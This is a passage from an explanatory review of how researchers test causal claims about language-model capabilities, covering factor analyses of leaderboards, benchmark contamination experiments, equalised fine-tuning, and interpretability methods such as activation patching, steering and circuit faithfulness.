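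The method also produces an order even if none exists, because it assumes every pair of capabilities is causally related. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that two capabilities might only be correlated. When they applied the method to three mathematics subjects from the MMLU benchmark, the first factor resembled college mathematics, and elementary and high-school mathematics came later. They call this result counterintuitive. If the arrows showed which skills build on which, we would expect elementary mathematics to come first.

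### How much of the chain comes from the data?

Even if every assumption holds, the data do not fully determine the capabilities. Each capability could be mixed with any amount of the ones before it, and the model would fit equally well once the loadings were adjusted. Jin and colleagues prove that their method cannot remove this ambiguity. They attribute it to the problem rather than the method, since the alternatives all produce the same scores.

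The choice of mixture affects the arrows, however. If we redefine the third factor by subtracting 0.3 times the second, the effect of the second on the third drops by 0.3 in every group. The data can show that the effect is larger for Qwen models than for Llama models, but not whether it is positive. Jin and colleagues settle this by choosing, for each factor, the mixture that best matches a single benchmark. The results they report before and after this choice imply these effects of the second factor on the third:

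| Base model | Before matching to benchmarks | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.69 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.63 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.23 | 0.54 |

The matching also rescales the factors, so only the signs and the order can be compared between the columns. All four effects change from negative to positive, although the two versions fit the scores equally well.

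The positive version is easier to interpret, but its factors don't quite match their names. The "instruction following" factor is 0.93 times the IFEval score plus 0.77 times the MATH score, minus about a quarter of each of the other four scores. The "mathematical reasoning" factor is almost exactly the MATH score. An arrow from "instruction following" to "mathematical reasoning" therefore connects a mixture that already includes the MATH score to a factor that is nearly identical to that score.

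Once the first two factors are taken into account, IFEval and MATH each explain 100% of the third factor's variance, after rounding. By this criterion, the chain could just as well have ended in instruction following.

The more basic problem is that a factor nearly identical to the MATH score cannot explain that score. Jin and colleagues' model assumes that capabilities cause scores, so no result could have shown otherwise.

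### The fine-tuning check

Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment, fine-tuning four base models on the roughly 500 prompts in IFEval, with answers written by GPT-4. If instruction following affects mathematics, training a model to follow instructions should raise its MATH score. The last column below is the rise in the "instruction following" factor multiplied by that factor's fitted effect on mathematics. For Llama-3-8B, this is about 35 × 0.27 ≈ 9 points.

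| Base model | IFEval score | MATH score | Rise in MATH that the fitted effect implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% | 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% | 11 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% | 11 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% | Not in the causal model |

The Qwen models improved at mathematics and Llama-3-8B did not, which agrees with the larger fitted effects for Qwen. (Jin and colleagues' project page (2025) lists Llama-3-8B among the models that improved, but the paper's figures show no change.) But the gains were less than half what the fitted effects imply, and the paper gives no error margins for them.

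One possible reason for the shortfall is that the models trained on the test's own prompts. This may have raised their IFEval scores more than their general ability to follow instructions, which would make the implied gains too high. But in that case, the experiment would not have been a clean intervention on instruction following.

Jin and colleagues also point to the leaderboard's instruction-tuned models, excluding those that specialise in mathematics. The remaining models based on Qwen2.5-14B average 55% on MATH, compared with 29% for the base model. This gain is much bigger, but general-purpose instruction-tuned models may also have been trained on plenty of mathematics.

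The other two capabilities were harder to change. Fine-tuning on BIG-Bench Hard barely improved scores on that benchmark, even on the questions used for training, so the arrow from general problem solving to instruction following has not been tested experimentally. Jin and colleagues did not try to improve mathematics alone, because training that targets it often damages other skills. As a result, no one tested whether improving mathematics would leave instruction following unchanged, as the arrow from instruction following to mathematics implies.

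The first arrow is also less stable than the second. When Jin and colleagues added two more base models, the first factor changed from general problem solving to a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills. The second arrow remained, although the effect for Llama-3-8B fell from 0.27 to 0.12. They say their causal conclusions apply only to the four base models they chose.

I think this study shows that training on instructions can raise the MATH scores of some Qwen models. Jin and colleagues observe that part of a gain on MATH may come from following instructions better rather than from better mathematical reasoning. The evidence for this comes mostly from the small fine-tuning experiment, and it is a reason to be careful about treating MATH scores as a measure of mathematical reasoning.

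### A test that can reject a common cause

Analysts can test the assumption that capabilities cause scores. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) shows that a common-cause model makes predictions that data can contradict, even though nobody observes the latent variable.

Their test uses an outside variable, Z, which can be anything that is not one of the scores. In our case, Z could be whether a model received a certain kind of training. Suppose the scores are centred, so that each has an average of 0, and Z is related to them only through the latent variable. Then:

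score = loading × latent variable + error

average score at a given Z = loading × average latent variable at that Z

The error drops out of the second line because it averages 0 whatever the value of Z. If Z changes, the average of the latent variable changes by some amount, and each average score must change by its loading times that amount. The changes in the average scores are therefore proportional to their loadings.

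For example, suppose two benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4. To find how far the latent variable must have moved, we divide each change in score by its loading:

| Change in the two scores | Implied change in the latent variable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 | Passes |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and 0/0.4 = 0 | Fails |

In the second case, the latent variable would have to both move by 0.5 and stay where it was, so the training must have affected at least one score by another route. These numbers are only an illustration. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to a questionnaire, not to benchmarks.

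Because real scores are noisy, the changes will never be exactly proportional, so the test measures whether they are further from proportional than chance would explain. The questionnaire was the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and Z was whether a person died within four years. Four of the five answers predicted death to a similar degree, but the fifth hardly predicted it at all. The five differences between the people who died and those who survived could take any values without the common-cause model, but under the model they must equal the five loadings times a single number. That leaves four ways in which the data can depart from the model.

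VanderWeele and Vansteelandt combine these disagreements into one statistic, which should be around 4 if the model is right. For 12,135 people it was 57.25, far too high to be due to chance. An earlier version of the analysis used a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits the data with and without the proportionality requirement. That statistic was 67.23, and its expected value was also about 4.

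The first test's result of 57.25 depends on estimates of the loadings, and those estimates assume that the errors in different answers are unrelated. A second test doesn't use the estimates, but it needs at least three groups of people, because with only two, some loadings will always match the differences between them. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt made four groups by combining survival with whether people exercised at least once a week. The statistic was 141.73, when it should have been around 8 if the hypothesis being tested were true.

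### Passing and failing

Failing the test is much more informative than passing it. Raising scale passes in both the imaginary world with one capability and the one with three separate skills, because it raises all the scores in proportion to their loadings. A training change can also pass by coincidence. If it only teaches models to format their answers, and formatting matters twice as much on the first benchmark as on the second, the scores might rise by 0.4 and 0.2 without any change in the capability. With few models, the test may also miss a real difference.

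VanderWeele and Vansteelandt say that passing would count as evidence, though not proof, if the proportions held for many different treatments and outcomes. For benchmarks, that would mean trying changes that have little in common, such as new training data, a different training method and a smaller network, because a single coincidence is unlikely to explain every pass.

The test is well suited to leaderboards in one respect, because Z doesn't have to cause anything. If the latent variable is the only link between Z and the scores, the proportions must hold even when a confounder affects both Z and the latent variable. The test therefore doesn't require a randomised experiment.

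Jin and colleagues' data provide a rough example. They estimated how much fine-tuned models differ from pretrained ones that used the same amount of computation in pretraining:

| Benchmark | Estimated difference, in points |
|---|---|
| IFEval | +13.9 |
| MATH Level 5 | +3.7 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | +1.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.9 |
| GPQA (science questions) | −2.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | −4.4 |

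They warn that these differences may not be effects of fine-tuning, since developers may choose different base models for different purposes, but that doesn't matter here. If one general ability with positive loadings were the only link between fine-tuning and the scores, all six differences would have the same sign. Some of the smaller differences could be noise, and a proper test would need individual models' scores, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a single common cause.

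A failed test has several possible explanations. There may be more than one capability, in which case fine-tuning could improve one and weaken another. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt extend their result to several latent variables. The extended result can still be tested if there are more scores than latent variables, but each extra variable allows more patterns to pass. Alternatively, one capability may cause all the scores while fine-tuning also affects some of them directly. For example, training a model on leaked answers to one of two benchmarks might raise its score on that benchmark by 0.4 and leave the other score unchanged. The test would then fail even if a single capability explained every other difference between models.

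## What can be learned by changing the test or the training?

People who analyse leaderboards have to work with whatever differences developers happened to create between models. Experimenters can create a difference on purpose, and they don't have to open the network to do it. They can rewrite the questions and give them to the same model, or they can train models that are alike except in one respect. Such experiments can test several rival explanations for a high score:

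| What researchers change | What they hold fixed | Rival explanation they test |
|---|---|---|
| Names, numbers, wording or answer order in the questions | The model | The model remembers the published questions |
| How many copies of the test are in the training data | The rest of the training | The same, but with a known amount of exposure |
| How much practice each model gets at the type of task | The test and the practice material | Some models had more practice than others |
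| The amount of training data or computation | The design of the model | The score reflects scale |

### Changing the questions

In one problem based on GSM8K, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. A model could get 31 by calculating it or by remembering the answer from its training data. If we change the prices to $0.70 and $0.40 and the length to 40 minutes, the answer becomes 10 × 0.70 + 30 × 0.40 = $19. The steps are the same, but remembering the original answer no longer helps.

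Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made changes like this systematically. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
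| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

With new names and numbers, the smaller models did clearly worse, while GPT-4o and o1-mini did about as well as before. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems may have leaked into the training data. They also suspect that the models match problems to patterns they have seen instead of reasoning formally.

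The drops in the third column are less certain than they look. The significance test treated each score on the original problems as exact, but a score of 87% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the test should allow for uncertainty in both scores, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant on those assumptions. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they did on average on the altered ones. But all the models took the same 100 originals, so if these were slightly easier than their variants, most models would score lower on the variants.

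The variants have more three-digit answers, but Gemma 2 9B handled numbers of that size almost perfectly when asked for one sum at a time. Harder arithmetic therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, though small errors can accumulate over several steps.

The drops in the last column are much too large to be luck. For these problems, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five. But the added detail also changes the skills required, because the model now has to decide what to ignore. A model that can do the arithmetic might still fail because most school problems require every number they give.

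All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a historical baseline and do not describe the models of 2025 and 2026. Even in 2024, changing the numbers in the questions made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score. In Paul's earlier comparison, paraphrasing hardly changed how models ranked, but a ranking can stay the same even if every score falls.

In multiple-choice tests, evaluators can also change the order of the answers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) notes that smaller models have a particularly strong bias towards option A. Such a model scores higher when more of the correct answers come first, and shuffling the options shows how much of its score depends on their order.

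A model that does equally well on the altered questions was not just reciting answers to the originals. This supports the generalisation claim, at least for questions with the same structure. But the experimenter has changed only the questions, not the capability. A model with a separate routine for each of the 100 templates could get the same scores as a model with one general ability to reason about quantities.

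Evaluators can also change how they mark the answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used evaluation program scored the official solutions for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, at only about 70%. After they and the program's developers fixed the marking error, the same solutions scored 100%.

### Putting test questions into the training data

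Schaeffer and colleagues trained their own models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, so that they could control how many copies of the MATH test were in the training data. They included between 0 and 3,162 copies. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored little better than those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum.

The researchers then reworded the problems or changed the numbers, and scores fell back to about 0%, regardless of model size. So a model can get a nearly perfect score on a mathematics benchmark with almost no ability to solve slightly different versions of the same problems.

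Memorised answers were also fragile. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen few copies, but cut the scores of models that had seen many by a factor of up to 40. A model reciting a long solution has to get every step right, and one badly chosen word can make the rest go wrong.

A few copies can be enough to distort a score on easier benchmarks. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, combined questions from seven benchmarks, kept 10,000 of them out of the training data, and inserted others a set number of times:

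| Parameters | Never inserted | 4 times | 12 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The largest model beat the smallest by 10 points on questions they had never seen. After 144 repetitions, that difference disappeared, so the score no longer showed which model was better.

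These gains fade if training continues on other text. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of benchmark questions to the training data of OLMo-7B, a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters, which raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After they continued normal training for 13% of the remaining time, 87% of the gain had disappeared. Many recent models train on far more text per parameter than the models in the table, so a few copies of benchmark questions leaked early in training may not affect their scores.

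Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, ran a similar experiment with larger models (1 billion and 8 billion parameters). They randomly assigned each test question to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. Questions that appear often on the internet may also be easier, but random assignment made the questions with many copies no easier on average than the others, so the copies must explain the difference in accuracy.

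On three of the benchmarks, even a single copy raised the accuracy of the models trained on less text. Training on some of a benchmark's questions mostly did not improve accuracy on its other questions, and on WinoGrande it lowered accuracy. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a word refers to, using pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on sentences from pairs they had never seen. They seem to have memorized the answer without learning why it was correct.

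Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of MMLU questions and found that the models scored no better than guessing on the originals. This is only limited evidence that paraphrases don't help, because the models had little ability to begin with. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of ordinary text scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Training on paraphrases did help with invented biographies. A model that had read only reworded versions picked out a missing personal detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model that had read the exact text.

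Even random assignment fails if the questions are not independent. In ELLie, a test about words left out of sentences, many questions share the same opening sentence. Models trained on some of the questions correctly answered more than half of those held out of training, while models trained on none scored close to zero. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to measure how memorisation depends on the number of copies. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates, or questions that give away the answers to others, in all the common benchmarks they examined, and removed these questions before their experiment.

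*Gaperon* (2025) describes a case closer to normal practice. The developers deliberately added benchmark questions in the final stage of training an 8-billion-parameter model. The model matched the scores of leading models of similar size but did not greatly exceed them. The same score can have different causes, so this result does not imply that the leading models had also trained on the tests.

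This kind of experiment shows that memory can raise a score and by how much, but not how much of a commercial model's score comes from memory. It also doesn't explain the part of the score that remains without any copies. In Bordt's table, repetition explains the largest model's rise from 52% to 95%. The 52% includes some lucky guesses, but the experiment didn't change whatever else the model used to answer unseen questions.

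### Giving every model the same practice

Developers can prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions. They may add other questions and answers to the pretraining data, rewrite web pages to look more like exam questions, or choose the mixture of data that produces the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". They consider it acceptable, but it makes models hard to compare, because one model may beat another either because it is more capable or because it had more practice.

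The researchers could not find out how much each model had already been trained for the tests, so they gave every model much more of this training. They divided 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later. Developers' reports began to mention this kind of training around that time. The researchers then trained every model on the same material: about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests to prepare for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems to prepare for GSM8K.

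Before this training, newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models that had used the same amount of computation. Afterwards, the estimated lead was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2), so the study detected no remaining gap. A lead of 6 points on GSM8K, about a third of the original, is still possible given the standard error.

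Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the gap themselves. They trained copies of the older models on tasks like those in the test, and the copies then outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. After both groups received more of this training, the gap disappeared again.

The newer models were apparently better at multiple-choice questions without having more knowledge, because their lead depended on the question format. MMLU normally lists four lettered options, and the model picks one. In the "cloze" format, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant lead on MMLU in this format. On ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that normally use the cloze format, they had a significant lead only after the researchers rewrote the questions as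 multiple choice. Leaked MMLU questions are a less likely explanation for the lead, because memorizing them would not help with ARC.

After equal practice, the newer models' lead on five harder benchmarks shrank but remained significant on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. The newer models may still have been better practiced, since the practice material was not designed for these tests, or they may have been better at the subject matter.

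The causal interpretation assumes that the extra practice made previous practice irrelevant. The main evidence for this is that older models caught up, which is also the result the assumption is supposed to help explain. They might have caught up for another reason, such as training settings that suited them better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this by giving only the newer models the best of five learning rates, which control how much each training step changes a model. The newer models still led by only about half a point on MMLU.

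It is harder to tell whether practice teaches the subject or only the test format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their method to the aftermath of the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it. But altitude training makes people better at running at altitude, and practising on 600,000 maths problems may similarly make a model better at mathematics. If so, equal scores afterwards do not show that the models were equally good before. For MMLU, the cloze results suggest that practice mostly taught the format. GSM8K, where models already write out their own answers, has no such comparison.

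Practice can also reveal knowledge that a low score does not show. Without practice, the older models scored above chance on MMLU only from about the scale of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. After practice on 64,000 questions, they did so from about the scale of a 410-million-parameter model. The practice questions came from other tests, so the smaller models probably already contained some of the knowledge that MMLU tests but could not express it in the required format.

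### Changing the amount of training

After this practice, pretraining computation accounted for 95% of the variation in the older models' MMLU scores, up from 63%. Developers change the amount of computation or data whenever they train a larger model, but doing so is a poor way to isolate a capability.

Kearns points out that internet text contains the results of many kinds of human thinking, including political argument, mathematical reasoning and recalling historical facts. A model that gets better at predicting this text will tend to get better at imitating all of them. Training also adjusts parameters throughout the network, with no part set aside in advance for mathematics. More training can therefore raise every score whether or not there is one general capability.

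More training data can improve or worsen the same score. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much text as usual. Models that had seen no test questions got better at predicting the solutions to MATH problems, but models that had seen many copies of the test got worse, because the extra text diluted those copies. Someone who saw only the final score would have trouble separating the gain in general skill from the loss of memorized test material.

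Small training runs can separate influences that normally vary together. The main experiment by Wei and colleagues used eight models, one for each combination of two sizes, two amounts of text, and training data with or without the inserted material. With the same number of copies, the larger models memorized more, while the models trained on more text memorized less. Parameters and data therefore had opposite effects here, although leaderboard analysts often treat both as measures of scale.

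Further runs tested whether the timing of the exposure mattered. When the inserted text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model retained more than when the same text was spread throughout training. This would be hard to learn from leaderboard data, because developers seldom publish the order of their training data.

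These experiments are practical only for fairly small models. Training one of the 1-billion-parameter models on the smaller amount of text took about 35 hours on 32 graphics processors, and an 8-billion-parameter model took five days on 64. Schaeffer and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and number of copies, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. Their models were also too weak to solve MATH problems they had not memorised. Researchers can therefore use such models to study how memorisation affects a MATH score, but not how the ability to solve the problems affects it.

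Researchers could come closer to testing a capability with a small training run that changes one type of training material instead of the test questions. Suppose they train two models on the same text, except that they replace all worked arithmetic in one version with other material of the same length. If the model trained without worked arithmetic does worse only on mathematics benchmarks, that is evidence against a single ability behind all the scores. If every score falls in proportion to its loading on the common factor, the result passes the proportionality test that VanderWeele and Vansteelandt proposed.

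Even then, it would be unclear what the model had lost, because the researchers can't choose what it learns from the text they show it. Worked arithmetic problems teach calculation, but also how to break a problem into steps and where to write the final answer.

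## How does an intervention inside a language model work?

Removing worked arithmetic from the training data can change many things in a model at once. Researchers with access to the network itself can intervene more precisely by changing one component while the trained model processes a question and checking whether the answer changes.

### The parts of a language model

GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 117 million parameters, is small enough that researchers still use it for such experiments. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", it usually continues with "Mary". It does this in three stages:

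1. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers.
2. The vectors pass through 12 layers, each of which adds new information to them.
3. It uses the last token's vector to give every possible next token a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which copy information from one token's vector to another's. For example, a head might copy the name "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block of 3,072 units called neurons, which processes each token's vector separately. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also study features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. They can find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to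 represent each vector as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary.

Experimenters often measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer by that answer's lead, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A lead of 4 means "Mary" is about 55 times (e⁴) as probable as "John".

### Ablation

The simplest intervention is to remove a component's contribution and see what gets worse. But later layers still expect a number from that component, so the experimenter has to put something in its place:

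| Type of ablation | What replaces the activity | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The component may never normally be near 0 |
| Mean | Its average over many prompts | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Resample | Its activity on a different prompt | The result depends on which prompt that is |

Suppose a neuron's activity is 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the other half. Its only information is which of the two values it has. Replacing the activity with the average, 10, removes this information and changes the value by only 1. Replacing it with 0 removes the same information but changes the value by at least 9, and later layers may break down because they have never received such a value. The experimenter might then conclude that the information was important, when any unusual value would have done the same damage.

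For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes mean ablation as slightly more principled than zero ablation. But if the neuron were always either 0 or 20, its mean would also be a value it never takes. Resampling avoids this problem for a single component, although changing several at once can still produce an unusual combination.

### Activation patching

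Activation patching also uses activity from another prompt, but the experimenter chooses the two prompts so that they differ in one relevant way. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs, to which we can add some invented numbers:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and store its activations. "Mary" leads by 4.
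2. Run it on an altered prompt in which Alice gives the apple. Mary and John are now equally good answers, so the lead is 0.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one head's activity with the activity stored in the first run. The lead rises to 3.

The share of the effect that this head recovers is

(patched lead − altered lead) / (clean lead − altered lead) = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75%

If Mary gave the apple in the altered prompt, "John" would be the right answer and the altered lead might be −4. A patched lead of 3 would then be a recovery of (3 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 87.5%. This kind of percentage is only meaningful when reported with the two prompts.

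The prompts also determine what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" to "The Colosseum is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate those that deal with the language. Neither experiment would find components that do the same thing on both prompts. If we change 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, for example, patching may show where the model handles the first number, but not how it identifies the operation as addition.

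Some researchers have altered prompts by adding random noise to the important words instead of replacing them. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, using questions about facts. The peak effect of the feed-forward blocks was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, noise made a head that helps with the task look harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones, because this gives the model an ordinary sentence.

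The choice of measure also matters. A benchmark counts only right and wrong answers, so patching one head could reduce the lead from 4 to 1 without affecting the score, while patching another could reduce it from 0.5 to −0.5 and turn a right answer into a wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the lead when searching for components because it shows partial effects. But the lead can also rise because a patch has weakened the model's preference for the wrong answer, so they advise checking both logits. Showing that a component affects a benchmark score still requires measuring the score.

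### Needed or enough?

The experiment above restored a component's clean activity in an altered run. This is called denoising, and it tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. The opposite experiment, noising, inserts the component's activity from the altered prompt into a clean run to test whether the component is needed to maintain the behaviour.

The results can be very different. Suppose two heads, A and B, produce the whole lead of 4, and the altered prompt reduces it to 0:

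| How the heads work together | Clean run with A altered | Altered run with A restored |
|---|---|---|
| A adds 3 points and B adds 1 | Lead of 1 | Lead of 3 |
| The model needs both A and B | Lead of 0 | Lead of 0 |
| Either A or B is enough | Lead of 4 | Lead of 4 |

In the second row, A is needed but not enough, so denoising one head at a time would miss both heads. In the third row, A is enough but not needed, so noising one head at a time would miss both. Some language models contain backup heads that take over when another head fails.

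Restoring one component can also be enough to bring back an answer even when the model needs other components to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's stored activity brings back "Prize" because that activity already reflects what the head copied, but the neuron could not have produced it without the head.

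### Direct and indirect effects

We can also describe these experiments by the routes through which a change in the prompt affects the answer. The total effect of altering the prompt is to lower the lead by 4. The indirect effect through head A is the drop when we keep the clean prompt but set only A's activity to what it would be on the altered prompt. The direct effect, which here means the effect through every route except A, is the drop when we alter the prompt but keep A's activity as it was on the clean prompt.

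In the first row of the table, the indirect effect is 4 − 1 = 3 and the direct effect is 4 − 3 = 1, which add up to the total of 4. In the second row, both effects are 4, and in the third, both are 0. So when components interact, we can't divide an effect among them, and even if one head "accounts for 100% of the effect", another head may too.

A head can affect the logits directly, or indirectly through components in later layers. Researchers separate the two effects with path patching, which changes what a head sends to one destination and leaves its other connections alone. Suppose altering head A's output everywhere lowers the lead by 3, but altering only what it sends straight to the logits lowers it by 1. If the effects add, the other 2 points pass through later components.

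### Which variable does a component carry?

A component can be necessary and sufficient for a behavior without anyone knowing what it contributes. To find out, researchers propose an algorithm the model might be using, then use an interchange intervention to test whether the component plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with addition. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary, and adds the tens digits. It carries a 1 for 17 + 25 = 42 and a 0 for 30 + 47 = 77. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but set the carry to 0, the answer is 32.

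Now we do the same to the language model. We run it on 17 + 25, but replace the activity that supposedly represents the carry with the corresponding activity from 30 + 47. An answer of 32 supports the proposal. An answer of 77 would suggest that we had copied the whole result, and 42 that we had copied nothing relevant. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of sums and report how often the model's answer matches the algorithm's. They include pairs for which the answer should stay the same, because replacing a component that represents only the carry must not change anything else.

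The variable may correspond to a direction across many neurons rather than to a single head or neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a direction by training on examples, adjusting the direction so that swapping the activity along it produces the predicted answers as often as possible.

A successful swap can still be misleading, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains. Suppose a model has two neurons. The first is 1 on clean prompts and −1 on altered ones, but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but would change the output if it were active. If we take the direction that combines them equally and set the activity along it to its clean value during an altered run, the two neurons change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second neuron is now active and changes the output, even though neither neuron affects the output when the model runs normally.

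### Steering and weight editing

In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the model's activations:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

Researchers can get a direction by subtracting the model's average activity on one kind of prompt, such as prompts it answers, from its average on another, such as prompts it refuses. If the model refuses more often as they add more of this direction to its activity, the direction gives some control over refusing.

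This does not show that the direction represents refusal in the model's normal computation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a direction may mix several concepts or use a shortcut. For instance, a direction that raises a mathematics score might make the model write out more steps, which could help with many other tasks.

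Patching and steering change a model's activations while it runs, but not its parameters. Weight editing changes the parameters themselves, so it affects every later prompt. If a capability is a lasting organisation of the parameters, weight editing is closer to an intervention on a capability. A researcher might edit a model so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". But Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edits can fail when the prompt is reworded. An edit that fails this way has changed only how the model responds to particular wording about the tower.

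### How researchers find and score a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers treat the model as a network of nodes, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, joined by edges that carry information. They score each edge by importance, keep the highest-scoring edges and test whether these alone reproduce the behaviour.

Patching edges one at a time gives each edge's exact indirect effect, but requires a run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster approximation that multiplies how much an edge's activity differs between the two prompts by how sensitive the lead is to small changes in that activity. If the activity differs by 2 and the lead changes by 0.5 per unit, the estimated effect is 1. EAP assumes that the sensitivity is constant, but it often isn't, so a variant called EAP-IG averages it over several points between the two prompts. Other methods learn which edges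 they can switch off with the least change to the output.

To test a circuit, researchers keep its edges intact and usually patch all the others with activity from the altered prompt. They then calculate its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's lead − lead with everything patched) / (full model's lead − lead with everything patched)

Suppose the full model's lead is 4, patching everything reduces it to 0, and the circuit alone gives 3.6. The faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9. EAP-IG can often find circuits this faithful with few edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a median faithfulness of 0.90 across 69 tests in which the circuits contained 5% of the edges. With plain EAP, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3.

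Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Some heads lower the lead, so a circuit that leaves them out may have a larger lead than the full model. A circuit with a lead of 4.8, for example, has a faithfulness of 1.2. Such a circuit is useful if we want to find the components that help with a task, but it doesn't fully explain what the model does because it omits the heads that lower the lead.

### How well do the methods work?

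MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for finding circuits and variables. It has four main tasks: completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the science questions in the ARC benchmark. The circuit tests use four publicly available models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also use a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit.

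MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the results in two ways. The performance ratio is the average faithfulness across sizes, so higher is better. The model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 and one with a faithfulness of 1.2 are equally distant from the model, but the second has the better performance ratio.

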